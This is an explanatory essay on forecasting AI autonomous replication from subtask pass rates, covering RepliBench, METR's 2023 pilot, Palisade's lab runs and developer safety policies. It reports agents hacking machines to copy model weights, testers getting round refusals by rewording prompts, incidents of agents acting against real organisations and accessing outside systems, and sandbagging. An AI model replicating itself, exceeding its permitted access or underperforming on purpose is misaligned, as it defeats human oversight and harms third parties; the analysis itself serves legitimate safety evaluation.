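# From subtask pass rates to end-to-end autonomy in forecasts of AI replication

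## What component tests of AI replication measure

Autonomous replication is the ability of an AI agent to obtain computing power, run a working copy of itself on it and keep that copy running, all without human help. An agent is a language model plus its harness, the software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. A complete copy needs both the harness and the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. The harness is small, but the weights can take up more than a hundred gigabytes.

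Autonomous replication interests safety researchers mainly because a system capable of it would be hard to switch off, since someone would have to find and disable every copy. Earlier versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks listed it as a capability that called for safeguards. Both companies have since given it less weight, as Air, Volkov and colleagues recount in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, still tracks it.

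Most tests of AI replication score subtasks separately and supply the starting conditions for each, rather than running a replication from start to finish. Forecasters need the probability that one agent completes the whole sequence in one run, which no subtask score measures.

### The 2023 pilot

The practice goes back to *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a report from the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, since renamed METR. The report called the capability "autonomous replication and adaptation", which covered more than copying. An agent had the capability to the extent that it could make money, turn money or other resources into computing power, install its own weights and harness on new systems and improve itself, and notice when a strategy was failing and switch to another. The definition deliberately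 did not require an agent to be able to steal its own weights from its developer, because the team wanted a threshold that would still be useful if somebody had already leaked or stolen the model.

The team built four simple agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude 1.3, and ran each on 12 tasks. Each task had instructions for the agent, a prepared starting state, rules for which events a human overseer should simulate, and written criteria for "completed", "partially completed" and "did not complete". The overseers intercepted messages to real people, sometimes replied as the recipient, and edited out the model's refusals, because the team wanted to measure what the agents could do rather than what they were inclined to do.

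Nine of the 48 runs succeeded, all on the four easiest of the 12 tasks: finding a password in a file system, placing a phone call through a web service, looking up a figure on Wikipedia and listing the day's most-read BBC articles. The task closest to actual copying was to set up GPT-J, an open-source language model, on a rented cloud server. One agent got partway, renting a large server and downloading relevant code. The other three did not get that far.

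Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks they thought were easier than replication in the wild, so an agent able to replicate should solve most or all of them. Their four agents solved few of the tasks, so they judged all four far from being able to replicate. They did not extend this judgment to later agents, because better harnesses, further training of the same models or larger models could each change the result. They wrote that their tests gave no good assurance about a next generation trained with, for example, a hundred times the effective computing power.

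### Why testers cut the job into parts

In 2023, all four agents that Kinniment and colleagues tested would have scored zero on a test of the whole replication sequence. Those scores would have given little information about how far the agents were from succeeding or what was holding them back. The agents often failed to open accounts with web services, and in an unbroken run that failure would have kept the team from observing any later step. For most tasks, the team therefore gave the agents account credentials and observed what they did next. The team also wanted indicators that would not all jump at once when a single skill improved.

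Even as models improved, a success rate of zero could still hide how far they got. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested several generations of models on a complete replication in a laboratory network. Excluding runs in which the model refused, GPT-5 succeeded in 0 of 47 runs, GPT-5.1 in 0 of 85, and GPT-5.4 in 12 of 36. The first two results gave no sign of the later rise. The steps within the runs were more informative. In 46 of its 47 failures, GPT-5 had already obtained the login details for the target machine.

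Cost and risk are the other reasons for testing components. Machine time for a laboratory run is no longer much of an obstacle, since Air and colleagues put the hardware for their largest model at $5 to $8 an hour and a single replication at 30 to 60 minutes. A realistic run is costlier and riskier because it needs access to the open internet, money to spend, and dealings with companies that have not agreed to take part.

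AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 documents what can go wrong when agents are tested with open internet access and some safety filters off. The institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times under these conditions, using several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The challenge did not test replication, but a realistic replication test would need much the same permissions. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it could resume most of its evaluation work only around the start of October, after it had tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring.

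### RepliBench and its four domains

The most developed set of component tests is RepliBench, AISI's benchmark of 20 evaluations. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) sorts them into four domains: obtaining weights, obtaining compute (computing power), replicating onto that compute, and persisting there. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so tasks published by other groups are the best guide to what an agent might be given in each domain's subtasks and what might count as a pass.

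Obtaining weights means getting a copy of the model file. This would require taking the file out of the company's systems if the model is closed, but may only require a download if the model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the file. In the Palisade experiments, the weights were already on the agent's starting machine, and the agent passed this stage once it had a copy on the target.

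AISI gives the most detail about its subtasks for obtaining compute, such as passing the know-your-customer checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. A subtask of this kind can begin with an agent that already has an email account and a payment card, as one of the hardest 2023 tasks did. It then measures only what the agent does with them, not whether the agent could have earned the money.

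The GPT-J task represents replication onto compute fairly well. The tester supplied an account with a cloud provider. The agent had to configure a server, install the software GPT-J depends on and write some simple code, and it was told to confirm that the model could generate text. Air and colleagues used a similar criterion for a whole run, counting a replication when the new copy answered requests, even if that copy did not make another.

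Persistence means that the copy keeps running. One of the 2023 tasks required the agent to make sure that its own harness would restart within five minutes if the server rebooted or the program crashed. The testers put a stand-in for the harness on the agent's machine, because the real one ran elsewhere. All four agents failed. One never checked where the program was or how to run it, and then, while testing its restart script, issued a command that would have shut down the agent itself if the stand-in had been the real harness. The task is a mild test, because a copy in the wild would also have to keep running when bills went unpaid and people were looking for it.

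### Reading the scores

Four terms recur in this literature, and an invented example is the quickest way to separate them. A tester gives an agent a rented server and asks it to get a model running there. In ten attempts it succeeds three times. Its pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, is 30%. Its pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

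pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

which for p = 0.3 and k = 10 comes to about 97%. The same performance is a 30% or a 97% depending on which of the two the tester reports.

The tester now removes the server and has the agent attempt the whole task 20 times. She records milestones, which are checkpoints within each run that show how far the agent got. The agent obtains a machine in 15 runs, gets a copy to answer requests in 4, and has the copy still running a day later in 2. The end-to-end success rate, the share of runs in which the agent completes the whole sequence without human help, is 2 in 20, or 10%.

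Air and colleagues cite a RepliBench result in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, scored above 50% pass@10 on 15 of the 20 task families. If attempts are independent, a model that passes a single task about 7% of the time has a better than even chance of passing it at least once in ten attempts. A model with that pass rate can't be relied on to complete the task in the middle of a longer run.

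AISI's trend figures are average pass rates. The institute gives each model ten attempts at each task and averages the share that succeed across tasks. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 scored under 5%. By summer 2025, two models had scored above 60%. This fast rise supports the 2023 team's refusal to vouch for later models, but the scores are still averages over separate tasks, each started from a state the testers had prepared.

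The average also doesn't show how scores differ between stages. In results from the third quarter of 2025, AISI gives the top score in each domain as 80% for obtaining weights, 84% for obtaining compute, 46% for replicating onto compute and 70% for persisting there. AISI concludes that models do best at the early stages and struggle at the later ones. This fits the third domain better than the fourth, where the best model did reasonably well, though the other four models tested may have lagged behind it. The four top scores may also come from different models, so they can't be taken as the profile of one agent. They are now more than a year old and a poor guide to current models. In the Palisade experiments, the share of complete runs that succeeded rose from 16% with Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, to 81% with Opus 4.6, released the following February.

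### What a failure shows and what a pass shows

If a component is necessary for replication, an agent's chance of replicating cannot be higher than its chance of succeeding at that component. An agent that cannot get a model running on a server cannot replicate, however good it is at buying servers. Failure on a necessary component is therefore evidence against the whole capability, and a single such failure can outweigh any number of good scores elsewhere. But an agent may pass every component and still fail to replicate. This asymmetry is why the rule for combining scores (an average, the lowest score, a product) matters so much.

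The argument from failure holds only if the failed subtask is necessary for replication, which is harder to establish than it looks. An agent that takes over somebody else's machine, as the agents at Palisade did, doesn't need to pass identity checks at a bank or cloud provider. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from Anthropic, consider small models that would spread across cheap household devices, such as off-brand TV boxes, and never deal with a cloud provider. Stealing weights is necessary only if the model's weights haven't been published.

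Even a checklist that testers write for their own experiment can contain a step the agent does not need. On one target in the Palisade chain, Air and colleagues recorded 90 of 114 runs logging in and 107 gaining full control, the milestone meant to follow login. Some runs had bypassed the login. A low score on a component rules out only the routes that require it, so the evaluator has to argue separately that no other route exists.

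A failure also shows that an agent lacks an ability only if the agent was performing at its best. Kinniment and colleagues said their results put no upper bound on the risk from a given model, because somebody else might build a better agent from it. AISI says its own tests have a similar limit, because it often lacks the access to train models further and does not always tailor the harness. In its cybersecurity tests, a better harness alone raised one model's score by nearly 10 percentage points. A model might also sandbag, or deliberately underperform. AISI found that models can do this when told to, but when it searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests, it found no model reasoning openly about doing so unprompted.

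AISI acknowledges in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that a perfect score on RepliBench would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate, or that it would try to. The tasks are simplified versions of the real actions. In the real world, an agent would also have to perform those actions in sequence and without being noticed, and separate subtasks don't test either ability.

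In simplified evaluations, Zhou and Freeman found that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer (small by current standards) can complete many of the individual steps of replication but make mistakes when they have to combine them from end to end. The larger model GLM-5.2 and stronger ones could complete the entire sequence.

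## Averages, weakest links and products

An invented example shows how much the rule for combining pass rates matters. A tester splits replication into five subtasks and measures an agent's pass rate on each: 95% for obtaining the weights, 10% for renting a server from a provider that checks its customers' identities, 90% for installing the software, 90% for getting the copy to answer requests, and 85% for keeping it running. Another agent passes each subtask 74% of the time. The table shows the scores of the lopsided agent and the uniform agent under four rules, where p₁ to pₙ are the pass rates on n subtasks.

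| Rule | Formula | Lopsided agent | Uniform agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n | 74% | 74% |
| Share of subtasks at or above a threshold t (here 50%) | (number of subtasks with p ≥ t) / n | 80% | 100% |
| Minimum | lowest of p₁, …, pₙ | 10% | 74% |
| Product | p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ | 6.5% | 22% |

### The mean and the share of subtasks passed

The mean is the chance that an agent succeeds if the tester picks one subtask at random and allows one attempt. Using it to measure replication assumes that strength in one subtask makes up for weakness in another. That assumption is wrong for a sequence in which every step has to work, though it is reasonable for a school exam. The lopsided agent's mean rises by two points whether it improves from 10% to 20% at renting a server or from 90% to 100% at installing software. But the first improvement doubles the product to 13%, while the second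 raises it only to 7.3%.

The mean also depends on which subtasks the tester includes. If the tester adds five more necessary subtasks and the lopsided agent passes each 95% of the time, its mean rises to 84.5%, but its product falls to 5.1% because it now has more ways to fail.

For a given mean, the product is highest when all the rates are equal. With a mean of 74% over five subtasks, the product can be at most about 22%. It can also be zero, because four subtasks at 92.5% and one at zero average 74%. A mean over five subtasks guarantees a product above zero only if it exceeds 80%. A very high mean limits the product to a narrow range, which at a mean of 90% is between 50% and 59%.

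Averages are still useful for tracking general progress. They respond to improvement on any subtask, pool many attempts, and start to rise long before an agent can complete a whole run. The rise in AISI's average is good evidence that models got better at this kind of task. But a score of 60% doesn't mean that a model is 60% of the way to replicating or has a 60% chance of doing it.

The share of subtasks whose pass rate reaches a threshold measures how much of the checklist an agent has covered. Using this measure means assuming that the threshold marks a real difference in ability, since with a threshold of 50%, a rate of 95% counts the same as 50%, and 49% counts the same as zero. The choice of threshold can reverse a ranking. At 50%, the uniform agent covers all five subtasks and the lopsided agent covers four. At 80%, the lopsided agent still covers four and the uniform agent covers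 none.

### The weakest link

Under the weakest-link rule, the score for the whole capability is the score of its weakest necessary component. This is the highest end-to-end success rate the agent could have, provided the component's score carries over to a real run. For the lopsided agent, that maximum is 10%.

Using the minimum as an estimate rather than a ceiling requires the much stronger assumption that every run that passes the hardest step also passes all the others. The resulting error is small for the lopsided agent, because one step causes most of its failures, but large when many steps each fail occasionally. For example, twenty steps with pass rates of 90% each have a minimum of 90% and a product of 12%.

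A component's score doesn't even cap the agent's overall success rate if the agent can bypass that component, as some of the Palisade agents did when they took control of a machine without logging in. Air and colleagues saw another workaround, which they had not suggested. In a minority of successful runs, the agent downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, instead of copying them from its starting machine. A low score for copying large files between machines would not have limited those runs.

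An agent might also buy the missing component, or a person might supply it. Replication with human help is no longer autonomous, but it may still be dangerous. Air and colleagues consider people who deliberately release self-replicating agents as well as agents that act on their own initiative. If an accomplice gives the lopsided agent a server, its ceiling rises from 10% to 85%, and the product of its pass rates on the remaining steps is 65%. The 10% score is therefore little reassurance unless the agent acts alone.

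Bad testing can also distort the result, because the rule uses only the worst score. If the uniform agent had ten attempts at each subtask, chance alone would bring the lowest of its five scores down to about 58% on average. Poor elicitation, meaning a failure to get a model's best performance, can cause larger errors. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its 2024 evaluations lacked basic techniques such as prompting the model to reason step by step. The company thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low, but an employee commenting on the LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* wrote that the underestimate was significant, though the models were too far below the thresholds for it to matter.

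The weakest-link rule can also overestimate end-to-end ability, because testers can take the minimum only of the components they tested. In the Palisade experiments, the prompt specified which machine the agent should target. Air and colleagues therefore did not test whether the agent could find servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with GPUs, the chips that run large models, though they think this is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

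### The product

Probability theory gives an exact formula for the chance that an agent completes every step in one run:

P(all steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step n, given all earlier steps)

The product rule replaces each of these conditional probabilities with the pass rate from a separate subtask. This works if success at one step is independent of success at the next, and if the agent starts each step in as good a position as the testers would have set up. The assumption does not hold when steps tend to fail together, or when the agent notices a failure and tries again.

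Each factor must also be a necessary step, counted once. Multiplying all the scores on a benchmark ignores this. Eleven scores of 60% multiply to about 0.4%, but AISI's 11 evaluations are not successive steps of one run. Tasks in the same domain may test overlapping skills or different ways of reaching the same end. Measuring one skill twice lowers the product even though the agent is no worse.

### Necessary steps and alternative routes

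An evaluator can allow for alternatives by drawing the capability as a tree. An AND branch succeeds only if everything beneath it does, and an OR branch succeeds if at least one thing beneath it does. Engineers use similar diagrams, called fault trees, to work out how a machine could fail.

Suppose the lopsided agent could also rent a server from a provider that doesn't check identities, and that it succeeds at this 60% of the time. The invented example then looks like this:

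```
A working copy that keeps running (AND)
├── Obtain the weights: 95%
├── Obtain a server (OR)
│   ├── From a provider that checks identities: 10%
│   └── From a provider that does not: 60%
├── Install the software: 90%
├── Get the copy to answer requests: 90%
└── Keep the copy running: 85%
```

An AND branch uses the product rule. For an OR branch with routes that succeed at rates q₁ to qₘ, independently of one another, the formula is

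P(at least one route works) = 1 − (1 − q₁) × … × (1 − qₘ)

The agent therefore obtains a server with probability 1 − 0.90 × 0.40, or 64%. The pass rates for the other four steps multiply to about 65%, so the chance of completing the whole tree is about 42%. Without the extra route it was 6.5%, although the agent's scores on the original five subtasks are the same in both cases.

This calculation assumes the agent knows about both providers and will try both, and that failing with one doesn't lower its chances with the other. If it instead picks one provider at random and gives up when that fails, it gets a server only 35% of the time and completes the tree 23% of the time.

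The choice of route can also affect later steps. Suppose servers from the less careful provider often go offline, so that the agent keeps a copy running there only 50% of the time. The evaluator then has to move "keep the copy running" under each provider. If the agent tries the provider that checks identities first, its chance of completing the tree is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.50) ≈ 27%

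The estimate will be too low if the tree omits a route and too high if it omits a necessary step. The Palisade experiments cover one part of a larger tree. Air and colleagues define the capability as hacking a machine, copying the weights and harness to it and getting the model running there. The success rates they report don't measure how well the same agents could rent a machine instead.

### Anthropic's thresholds

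AI developers have also had to choose rules for combining task results, because their safety policies tie stronger safeguards to how models perform on tests. Anthropic (2023) used the share of tasks passed in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter safeguards than the one below. A model could reach ASL-3 through "autonomous replication in the lab", defined as a 50% aggregate success rate, which meant passing at least half of a set of tasks. The model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries.

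Anthropic listed five tasks as placeholders, so a model would have needed to pass three. The company wanted tasks that would take a human expert roughly 2 to 8 hours each. The list included fine-tuning an open-source language model, adding a feature to a web software package, and building a program that would spread an AI agent across undefended machines on a test network.

Anthropic chose the 10% pass rate because it expected that a model passing a task that often could easily be improved to pass far more often. It chose 50% as a cautious share of tasks, so that the threshold would trigger before a model became dangerous. It thought an ASL-3 model would still be unlikely to survive in the real world, or to get past even simple security measures protecting its own weights.

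The rule was therefore a sensitive alarm. An agent with a true pass rate of 10% on each of the five tasks would trigger it about 77% of the time. If those tasks were successive steps of one run, the same agent would complete the run once in 100,000 attempts. Anthropic had a much stricter standard in mind for real-world replication. Its early guess at ASL-4 included a model that could do all of the following: replicate, accumulate resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely.

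The policy was unclear about whether the 50% score defined the dangerous capability or was only a warning sign of it. The main text defined the capability by the score, while the appendix called the tests "warning sign evaluations". A later Anthropic evaluation report called the score a "yellow line". In the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the same employee explained that once a model passed a yellow line, the company could no longer rule out the dangerous capability.

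Air and colleagues say that version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024, reclassified replication as a "checkpoint" that did not require ASL-3 safeguards. In the policy itself, the checkpoint is the broader ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take 2 to 8 hours. Anthropic called this a step towards automating AI research and towards other capabilities that might need similar attention, such as autonomous replication. It aimed to have met the ASL-3 security standard, or be close to it, by the time a model reached the checkpoint.

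The checkpoint follows weakest-link logic. If a model failed to reach it, Anthropic would rule out the harder capability of automating AI research, but reaching it would not prove that the model has that capability.

In its review of the policy's first year, published with version 2.0, Anthropic concluded that the rules needed more flexibility. It had already replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks with others it considered a stronger test, and it conceded that the old wording could be read as requiring a policy change first. A critic from the organisation SaferAI, quoted in the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, objected that without numerical thresholds the company could change its criteria as models improved. Another commenter replied that the old thresholds had not been precise either, since the replication tasks were only illustrative. This is a fair reply, because a 50% threshold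 means little until the tasks are specified.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped replication from the ASL-3 thresholds, according to Air and colleagues. Anthropic's announcement (2026) gives no reason specific to replication. It says more generally that preset capability levels proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Models had clearly approached some thresholds, but evaluation methods were not good enough to determine whether they had crossed them.

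Anthropic says its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results aren't strong evidence that the risk is high. Component tests of replication have the same limit. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports, which assess capabilities, threats and safeguards together.

### OpenAI's move to a research category

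OpenAI used to cover replication under its Model Autonomy category. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split that category up and made "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" a research category. OpenAI commits to developing better threat models and tests for research categories, while for tracked categories it measures capabilities at each major deployment and prepares safeguards in advance.

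OpenAI did not track replication because it considered the threat models "not yet sufficiently mature", though it said replication could qualify later. Its test for tracking a capability is itself an AND rule, because the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

The definition of replication is also demanding because a model must meet every condition. It must be able to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources to maintain and expand its operations, and commit illegal acts that add up to severe harm, all without using capabilities from the tracked categories. Cybersecurity is one of those categories, so, read literally, the definition rules out hacking as a route to replication. An agent that spread by breaking into servers, like Palisade's agents, would fall under cybersecurity instead.

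In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz strongly disliked the change. He thought the risk was clearly not too immature to track, and cited RepliBench, published that week, as showing that models were close to autonomous replication. Subtask scores alone could not show that, but later evidence gave his worry some support. Claude Opus 4, released the following month, completed 2 of 36 runs in laboratory tests by Air and colleagues, although the target was easy to hack and the model was copying an open model's weights rather than its own.

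OpenAI has since described related abilities in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. One example in the highest of the framework's three loss-of-control tiers is a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity against active countermeasures. OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control criteria exploratory. It also says that some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but that a model can pass them without having it. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out.

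In August 2026, OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Cybersecurity rather than replication prompted the revision, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal cyber tests.

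## When failures are correlated

The product rule assumes that steps are independent, but failures are often correlated, so one failure makes another more or less likely. Separately measured pass rates contain no information about this correlation, but they limit how far the product can be from the true end-to-end success rate.

### Limits that hold without independence

Suppose an agent passes each of five necessary steps 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes all five in 59% of runs. In the worst case, no two failures ever fall in the same run. Each step then spoils a different 10% of runs, and only half of the runs succeed. In the best case, all the failures fall in the same 10% of runs, and the other 90% succeed. For n steps with pass rates p₁ to pₙ, the general formula is

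max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all steps) ≤ lowest of p₁, …, pₙ

The lower limit holds because the share of runs with at least one failure cannot exceed the sum of the failure rates. The upper limit is the weakest-link score.

These limits are close together when every step is nearly certain to succeed. Five steps at 99% each give an end-to-end rate between 95% and 99%. The limits are almost useless for middling scores. The uniform agent passes each of five subtasks 74% of the time, so its limits are 0% and 74%, while multiplying the five pass rates gives 22%. Most of the domain scores AISI gave for 2025 were middling.

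Both limits assume that the subtask pass rates hold in a real run. If the agent's earlier work leaves it in a worse position than the testers' starting state would, the end-to-end success rate can fall below even the lower limit.

### Where the dependence comes from

An early mistake can cause a failure later in the same run. An agent might install the wrong version of a program, pass the check for that step, and fail two steps later. A separate test of the later subtask would have supplied the right version, so the product of the subtask pass rates overestimates the chance of completing the whole run. A time limit has the same effect if an agent that copies the weights slowly has too little time left to start the model.

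Sinha and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), isolated one such effect by having language models look up numbers and keep a running total over many turns. The models made more errors once their history contained their own earlier errors. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises this effect as independent of model size, but absent when the models reason before answering. Showing a model only its most recent turns also helped, though this works only if later steps don't need older information. A replicating agent does need it, for instance to log in again with a password it found an hour earlier. The agent can also overflow its context window (the text a model can take in at once), which Air and colleagues list among the usual causes of late failures in their runs.

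Dependence between tasks, by contrast, makes the product of the pass rates too low. If one missing skill makes an agent fail at several steps, its failures are concentrated in fewer runs, and more runs have no failures. Suppose the uniform agent's 74% is an average over two equally common kinds of server, and it passes each step 95% of the time on the easy servers and 53% on the hard ones. It then completes the sequence on 77% of the easy servers and 4% of the hard ones, which is 41% overall and nearly twice the product of the averages.

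A model's attempts are dependent when it has the same blind spot each time. This doesn't affect a run in which the agent gets one chance at each step, but it makes any estimate that relies on retries too high.

Copies of an agent share their weights and therefore their faults, so their failures are correlated. This correlation doesn't change each copy's own chance of working. Compared with independent copies, it lowers the chance that at least one of several copies works and raises the chance that all of them work.

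### Hidden variation in difficulty

If a model always solves half of the tasks in a test and never solves the other half, its pass rate is 50%. Its pass@10 is also 50%, because nine more attempts at each task solve no additional tasks. A forecaster who put the average pass rate into the formula for independent attempts would get 99.9%. The table compares this case with two others that have the same average pass rate.

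| How the model's success rate varies across tasks | Pass rate | pass@10 | All ten attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every task | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 50% | 91% | 9% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The correct calculation applies the formula to each task first and averages afterwards:

pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k]

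where pᵢ is the success rate on task i. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this against records of small language models attempting 128 mathematics problems many times each. On any single problem, the chance of still having no success fell exponentially with the number of attempts, just as independence predicts. The average over all problems improved much more slowly, because a small share of problems had tiny success rates and dominated what was left.

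So repeated attempts can be independent once the forecaster knows which task the model is facing, but still look correlated to one who knows only the average pass rate. Ali (2026) reports compatible results in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*. He looked for groups of questions that a model tends to get right or wrong together, and found none when he drew each answer independently from one model. Such groups appeared when all the questions in one pass shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Testers can therefore create correlation themselves, for example by using a single prompt for a whole batch of attempts.

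Agents on longer tasks show the same pattern. In *CoworkerBench*, Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026) ran agents three times on each of 100 simulated office workdays. The best agent passed 68.2% of its runs. It solved 84.0% of the tasks at least once and 50.0% all three times. If the tasks were equally hard and the runs independent, those figures would be about 97% and 32%. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports an agent with a 78.7% success rate that handled all ten instances of 40.6% of task types. Raising the average rate to the tenth power would have predicted 9%.

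For a replication forecast, this makes a pass@10 score hard to interpret on its own. A score of 50% can come from a model that passes each task on 7% of attempts and would almost never complete a long sequence of them, or from one that always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest. The second model would replicate every time if none of the tasks it fails were necessary, and never if any of them were. Testers could show which kind of model they have by publishing the number of successes on each task.

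### Common-cause failure

Engineers who design safety systems have dealt with correlated failure for about fifty years, largely because it defeats redundancy. If two pressure sensors each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10,000 occasions. But one technician may have miscalibrated both, which makes joint failure more likely. In their lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen note that the field has no generally accepted definition of a common cause failure, though most definitions describe several components failing at about the same time as a direct result of a shared cause. They divide that cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, the shared property that exposes the components to the root cause. In the sensor example, the root cause is the miscalibration and the coupling factor is the technician.

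The most widely used model is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Beta (β) is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a common cause. In a simplified form, for n identical components that each fail with a small probability q,

P(all n fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

With a beta of 10%, the two sensors fail together about 0.11% of the time, eleven times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A third sensor hardly helps, because it doesn't reduce the first term. A checklist in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 gives betas between 1% and 10% for sensors, and an older checklist goes as high as 30%.

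The coupling factors among copies of an AI agent include the same weights and harness, usually the same prompt, and perhaps the same cloud account. Some factors are outside the model. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points to shared tools, monitoring data and sources of evidence, which can mislead agents even if they run on different models.

Betas taken from hardware are probably far too low for these copies. No study has measured a beta for replicating agents, but experiments with AI-written programs suggest the scale. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems, then combined the programs by majority vote. Groups of five programs from the same model achieved 24% of the gain in reliability that independent failures would have allowed, and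 groups from mixed models achieved 44%. Failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, where a backup matters most.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which human programmers, working separately, had made many of the same mistakes. They ran 48 agent-written programs on a million test inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent, and many of the programs shared a single geometrical error. Voting in groups of three still removed most of the mistakes peculiar to one program, though it left many of the shared ones. It cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 and the worst case from 10,469 to 419.

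Switching to different models helps only partly. Kim and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or model families may therefore overstate how independent a group of models is.

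The beta-factor model itself transfers less well than the idea behind it. It assumes that a common cause disables every component, but copies of an AI model make partly random choices and may land on different machines, so some could avoid the failure. The simplified formula also works only when failure rates are small. If ten copies each fail half the time and half of those failures have a common cause, a direct calculation gives about a 75% chance that at least one copy works, compared with 99.9% if failures were independent.

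Applying the model to the steps of one replication would be a more serious mistake. Redundant sensors are in parallel, so the system works if any one of them does, and shared causes of failure make it less reliable than independence implies. The steps of a replication are in series, so every one has to work. For given pass rates, shared causes make a series more likely to succeed, because the failures are concentrated in fewer runs. A forecaster who lowers the product of the pass rates to allow for shared causes is adjusting it in the wrong direction.

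A markdown can still be right because failures can cascade, with one fault producing the next. One well-known engineering definition of common-cause failure excludes these cascades, but they are why an agent's early mistakes are so damaging. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the equivalent in teams of agents, where one agent passes on a faulty result and the next accepts it. Agents built on the same model are also worse at catching such errors because they share blind spots. Common causes can therefore push the end-to-end success rate above the product of the subtask pass rates while cascades push it below, and subtask scores don't show which effect is stronger.

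### Refusals

When an agent refuses the task at the start, every later step fails too, so refusal is about as clear a common cause of failure as a replication test can produce. Air and colleagues counted refusals separately, including in tests of chains, where a copy on one machine tries to replicate onto the next. Each link in the chain, which they call a hop, had a different target. The refusal rate of one open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, ranged from 0% to 78% across hops.

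| Model and hop | Refusal rate | Success excluding refusals | Success including refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, first hop | 62% | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, second hop | 0% | 10 of 114 (9%) | 10 of 114 (9%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, third hop | 78% | 6 of 94 (6%) | 6 of 421 (1%) |
| GPT-5.4, first hop | 56% | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

The model did best on the first hop when refusals were left out of the denominator, but on the second when they were included.

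Multiplying the rates across hops widens the gap between including and excluding refusals. Excluding refusals, the three Qwen rates give about a 1 in 930 chance of completing three hops in a row. Including them, the chance is about 1 in 11,000, but this figure assumes that refusals at different hops are independent. Air and colleagues found that they could get around refusals by rewording the task, and an agent that passes its prompt on to its copies also passes on a wording that worked. If every run willing to attempt the third hop would also have been willing to attempt the first, the chance is about 1 in 4,200. All three figures assume that rates measured on separate hops also apply to hops completed in a continuous chain.

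Component tests can exaggerate the effect further. Suppose testers split a replication into eight subtasks and the model refuses each one 62% of the time. Multiplying the eight 38% agreement rates gives a 0.04% chance that it agrees to every subtask, but a model that decides once, at the start, would go ahead 38% of the time. Multiplying could also overestimate the chance that the model goes ahead, because it might agree to rent a server or copy a file when asked for only that, but refuse when it sees the whole plan.

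The figure a forecaster needs depends on who would be running the model. An estimate of what a model could do with its safeguards removed should leave out refusals. This estimate is the relevant one for open-weight models because, as Air and colleagues point out, anyone with the weights can remove safety training by fine-tuning. Kinniment and colleagues edited refusals out of their 2023 runs to estimate capability without safeguards. A cleaner method is to test a "helpful-only" version, which developers train to comply with every request. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* describes such models as important for measuring dangerous capabilities because ordinary models often refuse.

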